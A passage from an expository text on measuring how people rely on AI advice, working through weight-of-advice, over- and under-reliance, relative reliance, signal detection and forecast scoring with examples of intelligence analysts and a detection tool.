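So she moved more than halfway to the advice on one scale and less than a third of the way on the other. The earlier move from 30 to 50 percent with advice of 70 gives 0.5 on both scales, because 30 and 70 are symmetrical around 50. Log-odds suit questions about evidence, since independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. Percentage points are easier to explain and also work for answers of 0 and 100 percent, for which log-odds are infinite. A researcher who expects many answers near certainty should choose the scale before collecting data and report the other as a check.

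Odds also show that a final estimate beyond the advice may be sensible. Suppose an event had a 50 percent chance before anyone saw evidence. The analyst's sources bring her to 70 percent, and the tool reaches 80 percent from independent material. Multiplying the odds, 7 to 3 and 4 to 1, gives 28 to 3, or about 90 percent. If she moves to 90, her weight of advice is 2, and truncation records it as 1. If both had started at 80 percent, the combined evidence would justify about 94, but her weight of advice would be undefined and the researcher would have to exclude the case. Truncation and exclusion therefore discard information about some cases in which an analyst uses a tool's evidence well.

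### Comparing conditions

All of these figures would be the same whether the tool's advice was right or wrong. Nadia's 15 switches could be 15 corrected mistakes or 15 new ones, and telling which requires the correct answers. A higher weight can also still be too low, as results from Love and colleagues show. At first, the recommendations were off by an average of 0.75 percentage points, while people's own first answers were off by 3.06. People gave the advice a weight of 0.57, and their second answers were still off by 1.58, so they would have done better to follow it more closely. The researchers then made the recommendations worse, with an average error of 5.00 points against 2.91 for people's own first answers. The weight fell to 0.32, and second answers were off by 2.75, slightly less than the first answers.

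The same caution applies to the best-known result from this measure, that people give advice too little weight. Love and colleagues report a typical average weight of 0.3. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists possible reasons, including that people stay close to their first estimate and know their own reasons but not the advisor's. If two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, equal weighting is best, so 0.3 is too low. But an analyst who knows much more than the tool should give its advice less than half the weight.

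The measures are more useful for comparing groups that differ in one known respect. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people trying to detect lies received an AI advisor of low, medium or high quality. When they were not told its quality, they switched to its answer at statistically equivalent rates across the three levels. Telling them the quality reduced switching for the low- and medium-quality advisors and left it unchanged for the high-quality one. The switch rate alone showed that people had not distinguished the advisors without being told their quality, and that telling them changed their behaviour.

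Researchers can use weight of advice to test whether analysts treat a machine differently from a colleague. They would show two randomly assigned groups the same cases and the same advised figures, telling one group that the figures came from a tool and the other that they came from a colleague. Because the advice is identical, a difference in weight beyond chance must come from its supposed source. Liu and Sinchaisri could not isolate this effect, because each source advised on different tasks in a fixed order. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* found that clinicians estimating whether patients with advanced cancer would survive two weeks gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to another clinician's.

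An agency that has only operational logs may be able to measure only the agreement rate, but it can still use that rate as a warning sign. If agreement with a detector falls from 81 to 65 percent in a month, something has changed in the detector, the images or the analysts. The agency can find out which by having some analysts label a sample of the images themselves before they see the detector's labels.

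## Scoring whether reliance was appropriate

Once researchers know what each of Nadia's 100 images really shows, they can sort the images into eight patterns. They write each pattern as three digits, for her first answer, the detector's answer and her final answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

| Pattern | What happened | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both were right, and she kept her answer | 58 |
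| 011 | She was wrong, the detector was right, and she switched | 11 |
| 010 | She was wrong, the detector was right, and she kept her answer | 11 |
| 101 | She was right, the detector was wrong, and she kept her answer | 8 |
| 100 | She was right, the detector was wrong, and she switched | 4 |
| 000 | Both were wrong, and she kept her answer | 8 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, and she changed to the right answer | 0 |
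| 110 | Both were right, and she changed to a wrong answer | 0 |

Nadia's first answers were right on 70 images and the detector's on 80. Her final answers were right on 77, so the advice helped her, but she would have done better by accepting all of it. The question has only two possible answers, so either she or the detector was right on each of the 34 images where they disagreed. If she had picked the right answer every time they disagreed, she would have scored 92, because both were wrong on the other 8 images.

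### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The most familiar scores divide the images by whether the advice was right:

$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong advice followed}}{\text{all wrong advice}}=\frac{12}{20}=60\%$$

$$\text{under-reliance}=\frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{all right advice}}=\frac{11}{80}=14\%$$

Of Nadia's 12 over-reliance cases, 8 are errors she had already made alone (pattern 000). The detector's answer may have reassured her in those cases, but it did not cause the errors. It misled her on only the other 4 images. A supervisor who saw only the overall figures might still conclude that she accepts far too much and send her on a course about automation bias.

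If Nadia had kept her first answers and never looked at the detector, she would still have an over-reliance score of 40 percent, from those same 8 images, and an under-reliance score of 28 percent. These are the baselines for her actual scores of 60 and 14 percent.

As with the switch rate, not everyone uses the same denominator. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis divide both over-reliance and under-reliance by the number of initial disagreements, and they count as over-reliance only the cases in which a person abandons a right answer. Nadia's over-reliance is then 4 out of 34, or 12 percent, and her under-reliance is 11 out of 34, or 32 percent. These definitions make rejecting good advice her main fault, rather than accepting bad advice, as under the usual definitions.

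### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of scores in 2023 that leave out every case in which the person and the tool agreed at first:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{N_{011}}{N_{011}+N_{010}}=\frac{11}{22}=50\%$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{N_{101}}{N_{101}+N_{100}}=\frac{8}{12}=67\%$$

Nadia accepted the detector's answer in half of the cases where she was wrong and it was right, and kept her own answer in two-thirds of the cases where she was right and it was wrong. These scores describe her use of the advice much better than 60 and 14 percent do, because they exclude the errors she would have made anyway.

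Neither score means much alone. An analyst who always switches gets 100 percent for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance, one who never switches gets the reverse, and one who tosses a coin at each disagreement gets about 50 percent on both. For anyone who switches regardless of whether the advice is right, the two scores add up to about 100. Nadia's add up to 117, so she may have some ability to tell good advice from bad.

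The scores rest on only 22 and 12 images, so their 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, running from about 31 to 69 percent and from about 39 to 86 percent. The scores also come from different images for each analyst, so they are hard to compare between analysts. A very good analyst makes her initial mistakes mostly on hard images, where it is also hard to see that the detector is right. She could therefore have a lower relative AI reliance than a beginner who gets easy images wrong and recognises the correction at once.

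### Three views of the same decisions

Raees and Papangelis group their 22 experiments by the view of appropriate reliance that the scores are based on. Ten use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, ten use the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two use the dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and co-workers proposed. The eight patterns get different labels under the three views.

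| Pattern | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |
| 011 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| 010 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 101 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 100 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
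| 000 | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| 001 | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 110 | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance |

In the traditional view, every pattern that ends in a right answer counts as appropriate reliance, so Nadia's share is 77 percent, the same as her final accuracy. The appropriateness view covers only the 34 disagreements, of which she resolved 19 correctly, or 56 percent. Five of the 22 studies report this second measure as "accuracy with initial disagreement".

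The dominance view keeps all eight patterns and classifies them by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. Its labels can be confusing because a switch to a right answer counts as "beneficial over-reliance", while most researchers use "over-reliance" only for mistakes, so it is safer to report the digits.

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, combine the patterns into a single score for appropriate reliance. They count the cases with patterns 011, 101 and 001, add the shared errors (000) after which the person became less confident and the shared right answers (111) after which the person became more confident, and divide by the total number of cases. Including confidence makes sense, since a doctor whose correct diagnosis an AI confirms has some reason to feel surer of it, but changes in confidence can dominate the score. If Nadia's confidence never changed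 on the images where she and the detector agreed, she would score 19 percent, which they class as "insufficient". If it rose on all 58 shared right answers and fell on all 8 shared errors, she would score 85 percent, well into the "excellent" range, with the same final answers.

Cabitza and colleagues applied the score to six diagnostic studies with more than 300 medical professionals and got a pooled value of 28 percent, which they class as "poor". Many of the other 72 percent of cases may have been correct diagnoses that the AI confirmed without making anyone more confident, so the doctors did not necessarily handle them badly. The results are easier to interpret for cases where the doctors and the AI disagreed. The doctors kept their own answer in 72 percent of these. In five of the six studies, doctors who were wrong and saw correct advice kept the wrong answer more often than they changed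 it, although the difference could be due to chance in two of the five. In all six, doctors who were right and saw wrong advice usually kept their answer. The researchers conclude that ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. A study that measured only over-reliance would have missed this. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance.

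### Telling good advice from bad

Psychologists' standard way to separate how readily people say yes from how well they can tell when to say it is signal detection theory. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) mention in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers have applied it to the detection of AI errors. Each time Nadia and the detector disagree, her task is to tell whether the detector is right. Switching to its answer is a hit if it is right and a false alarm if it is wrong. Her hit rate is 11 out of 22, the same as her relative AI reliance. Her false-alarm rate is 4 out of 12, which is 100 percent minus her relative self-reliance.

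The theory assumes that the detector's answer strikes her as more or less plausible on each image, and that she switches when the plausibility passes some threshold. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but the two sets overlap. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})=z(0.50)-z(0.33)=0-(-0.43)=0.43$$

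Here z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means an analyst cannot tell right advice from wrong, as with Petra, who accepted labels at random. At 0.43, the two sets overlap heavily.

If Nadia lowers her threshold, she will switch more often and both rates will rise, but d′ will stay the same. If she switches to 80 percent of the right advice, a d′ of 0.43 means she will also switch to about 66 percent of the wrong advice. Her expected score rises from 77 to nearly 80, although she has become no better at judging the detector. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an intervention can raise accuracy merely by making people follow a good tool more often, so accuracy alone does not show whether they have learned to spot its errors. The amount of reliance also limits how accurate an analyst can be. With a detector that is right on 80 of 100 images, an analyst who overrides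 40 of its answers can correct at most 20 errors and must change at least 20 right answers to wrong ones, so she cannot score higher than the detector however good her judgment is.

Researchers should compute d′ from the disagreements only. Over all 100 images, Nadia's final answers match 69 of the detector's 80 right answers and 12 of its 20 wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.84. Her first answers, made without the detector, would have given 0.85, so the much higher score measures her skill at reading images and shows almost nothing about how she used the advice.

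Even the correct d′ for Nadia has a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.5 to 1.3, so after 100 images a researcher still couldn't say whether she can tell the detector's good answers from its bad ones. With so few disagreements, an analyst may also have a hit rate of 100 percent or a false-alarm rate of 0, which makes d′ infinite. Researchers commonly avoid this by adding half a case to each count and one case to each total before calculating the rates.

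### Following the tool too little, or on the wrong images

Nadia scored 77, which is 15 less than the 92 she would have scored by always choosing correctly between her first answer and the tool's. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman divide such a shortfall into the loss from following the tool at the wrong rate and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. To do this, they compare the person with an imagined decision-maker who chooses between the same two answers and makes the best possible use of the available information.

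They first calculate a baseline, which is the score this ideal decision-maker would get without looking at individual cases. She could only pick one source and stick to it, so she would choose the detector and score 80. They then calculate a benchmark, which is the score she would get if she saw each case, including the image, both answers and any explanation, and followed whichever source was more likely to be right. If the information always revealed which source was right, the benchmark for Nadia's images would be 92. Combining the two sources could therefore add at most 12 points, the difference between the benchmark and the baseline.

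The ideal decision-maker would follow the detector on 22 of the 34 disagreements, or 65 percent. Guo and his co-authors call this the appropriate reliance level. Nadia followed it on 15, or 44 percent, so by their definition she under-relies.

The last step separates the losses by restricting the ideal decision-maker to Nadia's rate of following the detector. The decision-maker may follow it on only 15 disagreements but can choose which, so she picks 15 of the 22 on which it was right. She then has 85 right answers: 58 from the images where Nadia and the detector were both right, 15 from following the detector, and 12 from keeping Nadia's right answers.

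$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{92-85}{92-80}=\frac{7}{12}\approx0.58\qquad\text{discrimination loss}=\frac{85-77}{92-80}=\frac{8}{12}\approx0.67$$

Reliance loss comes from following the detector too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong images. Nadia rejected right advice 11 times and accepted wrong advice 4 times, so she followed the detector 7 fewer times than she should have. Those 7 errors account for her reliance loss. Her other 8 errors form 4 pairs, each with one image on which she accepted wrong advice and one on which she rejected right advice, and they account for her discrimination loss. The two losses add up to more than 1 because she ended below the baseline of 80.

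The usual over-reliance score of 60 percent would lead a trainer to make Nadia more suspicious of the detector. This analysis suggests that she should follow it more often, and that she also needs help choosing when. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance also suggest more reliance on the detector, since she resisted good advice more often than she gave in to bad advice. The over-reliance score leads to a different conclusion because it includes the 8 shared errors, which the ideal decision-maker could not have avoided either.

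The weak point is the benchmark of 92, which comes from hindsight and assumes that Nadia could have worked out from each image whether she or the detector was right. If the images gave no clues, she would have done best to accept every answer from the detector and score 80, and the appropriate reliance level would have been 100 percent. Her 44 percent is too low in both of these extreme cases, but it could be too high if the images gave partial clues. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* therefore treats the hindsight figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, the researcher groups similar cases, works out which source does better in each group, and checks the result on cases left out of the calculation. This needs far more data than one analyst's 100 images.

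Usefully, the method can score payoffs instead of right answers. If missing a launcher harms an agency ten times as much as falsely reporting one, the researcher can weight the score accordingly, and the best rate of following the detector may change. The method does not yet suit probability estimates, where an analyst can choose a value between her own estimate and the tool's.

Guo and his co-authors reanalysed three experiments this way, and each time found something that the original scores had not shown. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark barely exceeded the baseline. This left people little room to improve on the AI, so the experiment was a poor test of whether they could. Bansal and colleagues asked people to answer questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT) with AI advice, and suspected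 that explanations made them over-rely on it. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would not have helped much.

In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again, and had some of them answer before seeing the AI's prediction, as in the two-stage protocol. Those who answered first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer may therefore bring people's rate of reliance closer to the ideal without making them better at spotting the AI's errors.

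### An experiment with 400 people

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used relative scores to test three ways to improve how people use advice from a large language model. They preregistered the design and analysis and recruited 400 US crowdworkers. Each participant answered two difficult LSAT reasoning questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. The researchers made the LSAT advice correct half the time.

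A control group saw the model's advice unaltered. A second group also saw a reminder to verify it. For a third, the researchers highlighted the words the model was least certain about. The last group saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The LSAT results were as follows.

| Advice | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
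| Unaltered | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Highlighting clearly reduced over-reliance, and so did leaving out the answer. People followed wrong advice 56 percent of the time in the control group, 38 percent with highlighting, and 37 percent when the answer was left out. Both groups also followed less of the right advice, but those drops were small enough to be chance. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice (last column). Only the reminder raised this ratio significantly (p = .04), and only on the LSAT questions. They tested the ratio for three interventions on the LSAT and at three thresholds on the jars, so a single result at .04 is weak evidence that reminders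 work.

Reducing over-reliance can also reduce reliance on good advice, and this was clearest in the jar task. When the researchers counted any movement toward the advice as reliance, leaving out the final answer cut reliance on bad advice from 85 to 57 percent, but it also cut reliance on good advice from 91 to 67 percent. People were also poor judges of their own decisions. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

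The scoring affects how well these figures can be compared with others. An LSAT question has five options, so a participant and the model can give different wrong answers. When this happened, Bo and colleagues counted keeping one's own answer as correct self-reliance, whereas Schemmer and colleagues' score leaves such cases out. Only 36 percent of first answers were right, so there must have been many such cases.

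The ratio also rewards caution. Nadia's is 50 divided by 33, or 1.5. An analyst who followed 2 percent of right advice and 1 percent of wrong advice would have a ratio of 2, despite hardly using the tool. In the experiment, the control group's ratio on the jars was 1.07 when any movement toward the advice counted as reliance and 1.45 when only near-complete adoption counted, even though the answers were the same.

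### Scores to report together

The most useful thing a study can publish is the count of each of the eight patterns for every participant. Readers can then calculate nearly all the scores above, including the ones the researchers did not choose. If the question has more than two possible answers, the researchers should also split pattern 000 by whether the person and the tool made the same mistake.

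In the text, researchers should report the accuracy of the analysts alone, the tool alone and the two together. For Nadia these are 70, 80 and 77 percent. They should then give relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, always as a pair and with the number of cases behind each, here 11 of 22 and 8 of 12. A study that compares two versions of a tool or tests a training course also needs d′ or the division into reliance loss and discrimination loss, to show whether analysts became better at judging the advice or only more or less willing to take it. Researchers should name their main score and write out its formula before collecting data, since Nadia's results alone could support a report of either serious over-reliance or serious under-reliance.

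When analysts see the advice from the start, researchers can't calculate the relative scores. They can instead report the usual over-reliance and under-reliance rates, along with how often a comparable group working without the tool gives the same answers as the tool.

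## Setting a standard when the correct answer is unknown

Without knowing what each image showed, a researcher cannot fill in any entry in Nadia's table of eight patterns or say whether her 15 switches in 34 disagreements were too many or too few. She switched far too rarely if the detector was right on all 34, but should never have switched if it was wrong on all 34.

Researchers who lack ground truth can wait for events to reveal the answer or invent cases with known answers. When they can do neither, they can check an analyst's judgments against one another, against expert opinion or against the evidence she had at the time. All these substitutes contain errors, and even random errors affect the results. Suppose the standard is wrong on a random tenth of Nadia's images. On average, her relative AI reliance falls from 50 to 49 percent and her relative self-reliance from 67 to 64 percent.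 The two then add up to 113 instead of 117, which makes her look slightly worse at telling good advice from bad than she is.

### Forecasts that later resolve

A forecast resolves when the event happens or its deadline passes. The researcher records the analyst's initial probability, the tool's figure and her final probability, then scores each with the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score}=(f-o)^2$$

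Here f is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

Suppose Leila puts the chance of a missile test by June at 40 percent. The tool gives 70 percent, and she raises her estimate to 60. The test goes ahead, and her score improves from 0.36 to 0.16.

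On another question, she gives a ceasefire a 30 percent chance of collapsing. The tool estimates 10 percent and cites monitors' reports, which she opens and finds convincing, so she moves to 15. The ceasefire collapses, and her score is 0.72, worse than the 0.49 her first forecast would have earned. The tool's estimate may still have been right, since events with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten. If it was, her move improved her expected score from 0.130 to 0.093, and it looks like over-reliance only because the unlikely outcome occurred.

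Luck averages out over many forecasts. If all Leila's questions were like the one about the ceasefire, she would need roughly 45 of them for a four-in-five chance of showing that the tool's advice had helped. She would need more if the events were linked, as events in one region often are. Collecting enough separate events takes time even in a very large study. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) describes a tournament in which 743 people made over 150,000 forecasts in two years, covering only 199 events.

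Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored real intelligence forecasts this way, though without any AI advice. They used reports that 15 Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote between 2005 and 2011. Internal versions of the reports gave numerical probabilities, which the analysts left out of the finished ones. Across 1,514 forecasts, the average Brier score was 0.074, and 94 percent of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50 percent. An average Brier score has three parts:

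$$\text{Brier}=\text{outcome variance}-\text{discrimination}+\text{miscalibration}=0.240-0.182+0.016=0.074$$

Outcome variance depends only on how often the events happened. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not. Miscalibration is the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, and does not measure trust.

A reliance study can calculate these parts for the initial and final forecasts. Advice that raises discrimination has helped analysts see which events are more likely, while advice that only reduces miscalibration may just have made their forecasts more or less extreme. Mandel and Barnes found that their analysts were underconfident, and that a formula pushing every forecast toward 0 or 100 percent cut the typical gap between forecast probability and observed frequency from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points.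 A tool that nudged these analysts in the same direction would have improved their Brier scores even if it contained no information about the events.

The method also leaves out much of an analyst's work. The researchers could score 39 percent of the 3,881 judgments in the reports. A quarter explained events instead of predicting them, and 15 percent were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely"). Others had no numerical probability or were too vague to check. When the researchers gave the vague cases partial scores, the average Brier score rose only to 0.090, so excluding them had improved the analysts' score only slightly. Two outside experts decided what had happened, and they agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts they both coded.

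These scores also measure the organisation's performance more than any one person's, because managers reviewed every forecast and colleagues often commented on it. A researcher who wants to know how one analyst used a tool has to save that analyst's figures before anyone else changes them.

### Forecasts written in words

Finished reports usually say "likely" or "we cannot rule out" instead of giving a number. In a later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), Mandel and Barnes translated such terms into numbers for 2,013 forecasts and again found good accuracy with some underconfidence. When a report has no single term to translate, a researcher can ask readers what probability it implies, but this method has led to a dispute.

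*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) used 99 forecasting questions drawn from 41 American intelligence reports. Five experienced analysts gave their own forecasts, read the reports and then stated the probability that each report implied. Stastny and Lehner compared these imputed probabilities with prices on an internal prediction market, where intelligence staff bet points on events. The imputed probabilities missed the outcomes by an average of 42 percentage points, while the market prices missed by 30, which suggested that the market was more accurate than the reports.

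In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) objected that the readers had not set aside their own opinions. Their personal and imputed forecasts correlated at .52. Their initial personal forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, close to the market's 0.188, while the imputed forecasts scored 0.252. The readers also differed greatly in skill, so the reports' apparent accuracy depended partly on who had read them.

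Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* that two forecasts of the same events will correlate even if neither influences the other. As a baseline, they correlated each reader's imputed forecasts with other readers' personal forecasts. That correlation averaged .26, compared with .43 when both forecasts came from the same reader. They estimated that personal opinion explained about 12 percent of the variation in imputed probabilities. They added that they had meant to score the reports as readers understood them, not any unstated probabilities the writers had in mind.

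Their baseline is a fair correction to Mandel's .52. But a study of reliance has to score what the analyst meant, and readers often disagreed about this. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the imputed probabilities differed by 50 points or more. A gap that large would hide a move like Leila's from 40 to 60 percent. Asking the analyst for a number when she writes the forecast is much safer. Mandel suggests asking analysts what numbers their own words stand for, or using the midpoints of the ranges that official American standards assign to seven probability terms.

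The same data give a reason not to treat a negative weight of advice as proof that an analyst ignored what she read. One reader began at 60 percent, thought the report implied 75 and then moved down to 25, which gives a weight of −2.3. Readers moved away from the forecast they inferred from a report in 37 cases, and 32 of these moves made them more accurate, compared with only 72 of the 153 moves toward the forecast. Stastny and Lehner suggest that readers had learned from a report's analysis while rejecting its conclusion. Recent news could also explain the pattern, because the readers had just considered events since publication.

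### Constructed cases

A researcher who can't wait for events to show the right answer can invent a case and calculate it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts such a case to test Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method that American and British government handbooks recommend. An analyst using ACH lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

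The analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience, had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. The analysts also learned 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and how common each trait was in each tribe. To find the right answer, the researchers multiplied each tribe's share of the population by the probability of each of the 12 facts in that tribe, then scaled the results to add up to 100 percent. This gave probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent, so the third tribe was the most likely, although the fourth was larger.

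Half of the analysts, chosen at random, used ACH on the case just after being trained in it. The others worked however they liked and received the training afterwards.

| Measure | ACH | No ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100) | 177 | 154 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | .68 | .17 |

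ACH made analysts much better at recognising useful evidence, but it did not make their probabilities more accurate. The group without ACH did better on error and on the sums, though both differences could be due to chance. Random guesses would have been off by 33 points on average, so neither group did very well.

A study of reliance could add a tool that gives advice to a case like this. Because the researchers know the right probabilities, they can set the quality of the advice and calculate how far an ideal analyst should move toward it. They can apply the same principle by planting known mistakes in a machine-written draft. They can also use one well-made case with many participants, without waiting for events to reveal the answer.

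However, this answer depends on treating the 12 facts as independent within each tribe. Two of the facts concerned which languages the man spoke, and an analyst might reasonably think that speaking one affects the chance of speaking the other. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the task did not require independence, though they found no sign that participants had assumed anything else. They also told participants that a truth serum had made the man's answers truthful, which removed the possibility of deception, one of the main reasons an analyst might sensibly distrust a tool.

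### Coherence and consistency

Researchers can detect some errors without knowing the correct answer. If several hypotheses cover every possibility and only one can be true, their probabilities must add up to 100 percent. The British analysts' totals of 154 and 177 show that at least one of their figures was too high, whichever tribe the man came from. The same analysts' totals were much closer to 100, averaging 98 and 95, when they judged only whether he belonged to a friendly or a hostile tribe.

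Checking whether an analyst's probabilities add up to 100 percent can reveal careless use of advice. Suppose an analyst assigns four groups probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of being responsible for a cyberattack, and a tool then gives the first group 70 percent. If she raises her figure for that group to 70 and leaves the others alone, her total becomes 130 percent, and she has probably copied the tool's number without considering what it meant for the other groups.

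Passing the coherence check is only weak evidence that an analyst's probabilities are accurate. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to the nearest set that added up to 100, which cut the average error from 23 points to 15. But the same adjustment cut the error of random numbers from 33 to 21, which matched the error of unadjusted answers from analysts who had worked without ACH. Coherence also did not identify the best analysts. When the researchers averaged the group's answers, giving more weight to the more coherent analysts worked slightly worse than weighting everyone equally.

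Coherence is especially misleading as a measure of reliance. A tool's probabilities usually add up to 100%, so an analyst who copies all of them gets a perfect coherence score even if the tool is badly wrong.

Researchers can also show an analyst the same case twice, some weeks apart. If her answer changes although she has learned nothing new, at least one of the two answers is wrong. A consistent answer may still be a repeated mistake. These checks take little effort and are best used to find answers that need a closer look.

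### Expert ratings

Experts can judge either the answer or the quality of the reasoning behind it. For reasoning, American intelligence agencies already have criteria in Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. The directive's nine tradecraft standards include describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty, considering alternatives and arguing logically.

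Under the standard on accuracy, analysts should make their message clear and not avoid difficult conclusions for fear of being wrong, according to War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition*. A report can meet this standard and still be wrong. The National Intelligence University (2024) notes that supporters and many critics consider the standards necessary but insufficient for good analysis.

In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested how closely raters agree when they use a slightly simplified version of the official rating form. The raters were postgraduate students, and the reports they rated dealt with invented problems. In the first experiment, 41 students rated 27 reports after reading the form. In the second, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, agreeing on a rating for a practice report. They then rated 13 reports individually.

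The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when scores differ only because of the raters and 1 when they differ only because of the reports. For reports that three people had rated, it was .29 without the practice session and .61 with it. The correlation between the students' scores and those of experienced evaluators also rose from .29 to .61. Even after practice, raters disagreed substantially about how well a report described its sources, how accurate its judgments were and how clear its logic was.

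The improvement is less certain than it looks. The confidence interval for the second agreement figure runs from −.10 to .89. The researchers had also chosen the 13 reports because students had disagreed about them most in the first experiment, so some improvement was likely even without practice. Students who had practised together also rated the same report, so they may have agreed because of what their small group had decided.

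The .61 is also the reliability of three raters' average score. The standard formula gives a reliability of about .34 for one rater, and an agency would have to average about six raters' scores to reach .75, which researchers often class as excellent. Marcoci and colleagues likewise conclude that no one should assess a report alone. At the office that issued the directive, two people rate each report independently and discuss their ratings, and a third checks the result. A researcher who uses this procedure should keep the ratings from before the discussion, because only those show how far the raters agreed independently.

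Even reliable ratings may be a poor measure of reliance. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" are meant to compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards. If an analyst accepts all their suggestions, her report may get a better rating even though she has not checked any of its claims. A panel that judges the answer itself, for example by examining an image and deciding what it shows, comes closer to ground truth. But this approach still measures agreement with experts, who may share the analyst's mistakes.

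### Judging by what the analyst could have known

Leila followed advice that she had checked and found well supported, and the ceasefire collapsed anyway. To judge her decision fairly, a researcher has to look at the evidence she had on her screen at the time. As one simple measure, the tool can log how often she opens the source behind a claim before accepting it. This measure is imperfect, because she may not open a source she already read that morning, and she may open one without reading it. The log is therefore more useful for claims that matter to the conclusion and come from sources she had not seen before.

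Researchers can also measure, without knowing the correct answers, whether an analyst follows advice more often when the evidence behind it is better. Suppose two analysts each disagree with a tool 40 times. In half of these cases, chosen at random, the tool cites two independent first-hand reports, and in the rest it cites one second-hand report. Amara switches to the tool's answer 16 times out of 20 when the evidence is strong and 6 times out of 20 when it is weak. Bram switches 11 times out of 20 in both conditions. Both analysts switch 55 percent of the time overall, but only Amara's switch rate depends on the evidence.

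Someone still has to decide what counts as better evidence, preferably before the study begins. It is also unclear how large Amara's difference should be. She may be responding to superficial signs, such as the number of citations, and an adversary who plants two convincing reports could mislead her more easily than Bram. Handling evidence well also does not guarantee good answers. ACH improved the British analysts' ratings of the evidence but not their probabilities. These measures can show that an analyst used a tool sensibly, but researchers still need some cases with known answers to find out whether the tool made her more accurate.

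### Keeping the tool's answer from the panel

Panel members who have seen the tool's output may rely on it themselves. Suppose a panel looks at the detector's labels while deciding what Nadia's 100 images show. It accepts 10 of the detector's 20 wrong labels, spread evenly across the patterns, and judges the other 90 images correctly.

| | True answers | Panel's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's accuracy | 80% | 90% |
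| Nadia's final accuracy | 77% | 79% |
| Times she rightly rejected wrong advice | 8 | 4 |
| Times she wrongly rejected right advice | 11 | 15 |

The panel has marked four of Nadia's best decisions as mistakes. The detector's lead over her has grown from 3 points to 11, so a manager would probably tell her to defer to it more. The more a panel relies on the tool, the higher it will score analysts who do the same.

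Telling the panel to ignore the labels may not be enough. Stastny and Lehner's readers were clearly told to consider only what a report said, yet the readers' own opinions affected the results, even by Lehner and Stastny's lower estimate. Mandel compares the readers to judges, who struggle to disregard inadmissible evidence even when they know they should.

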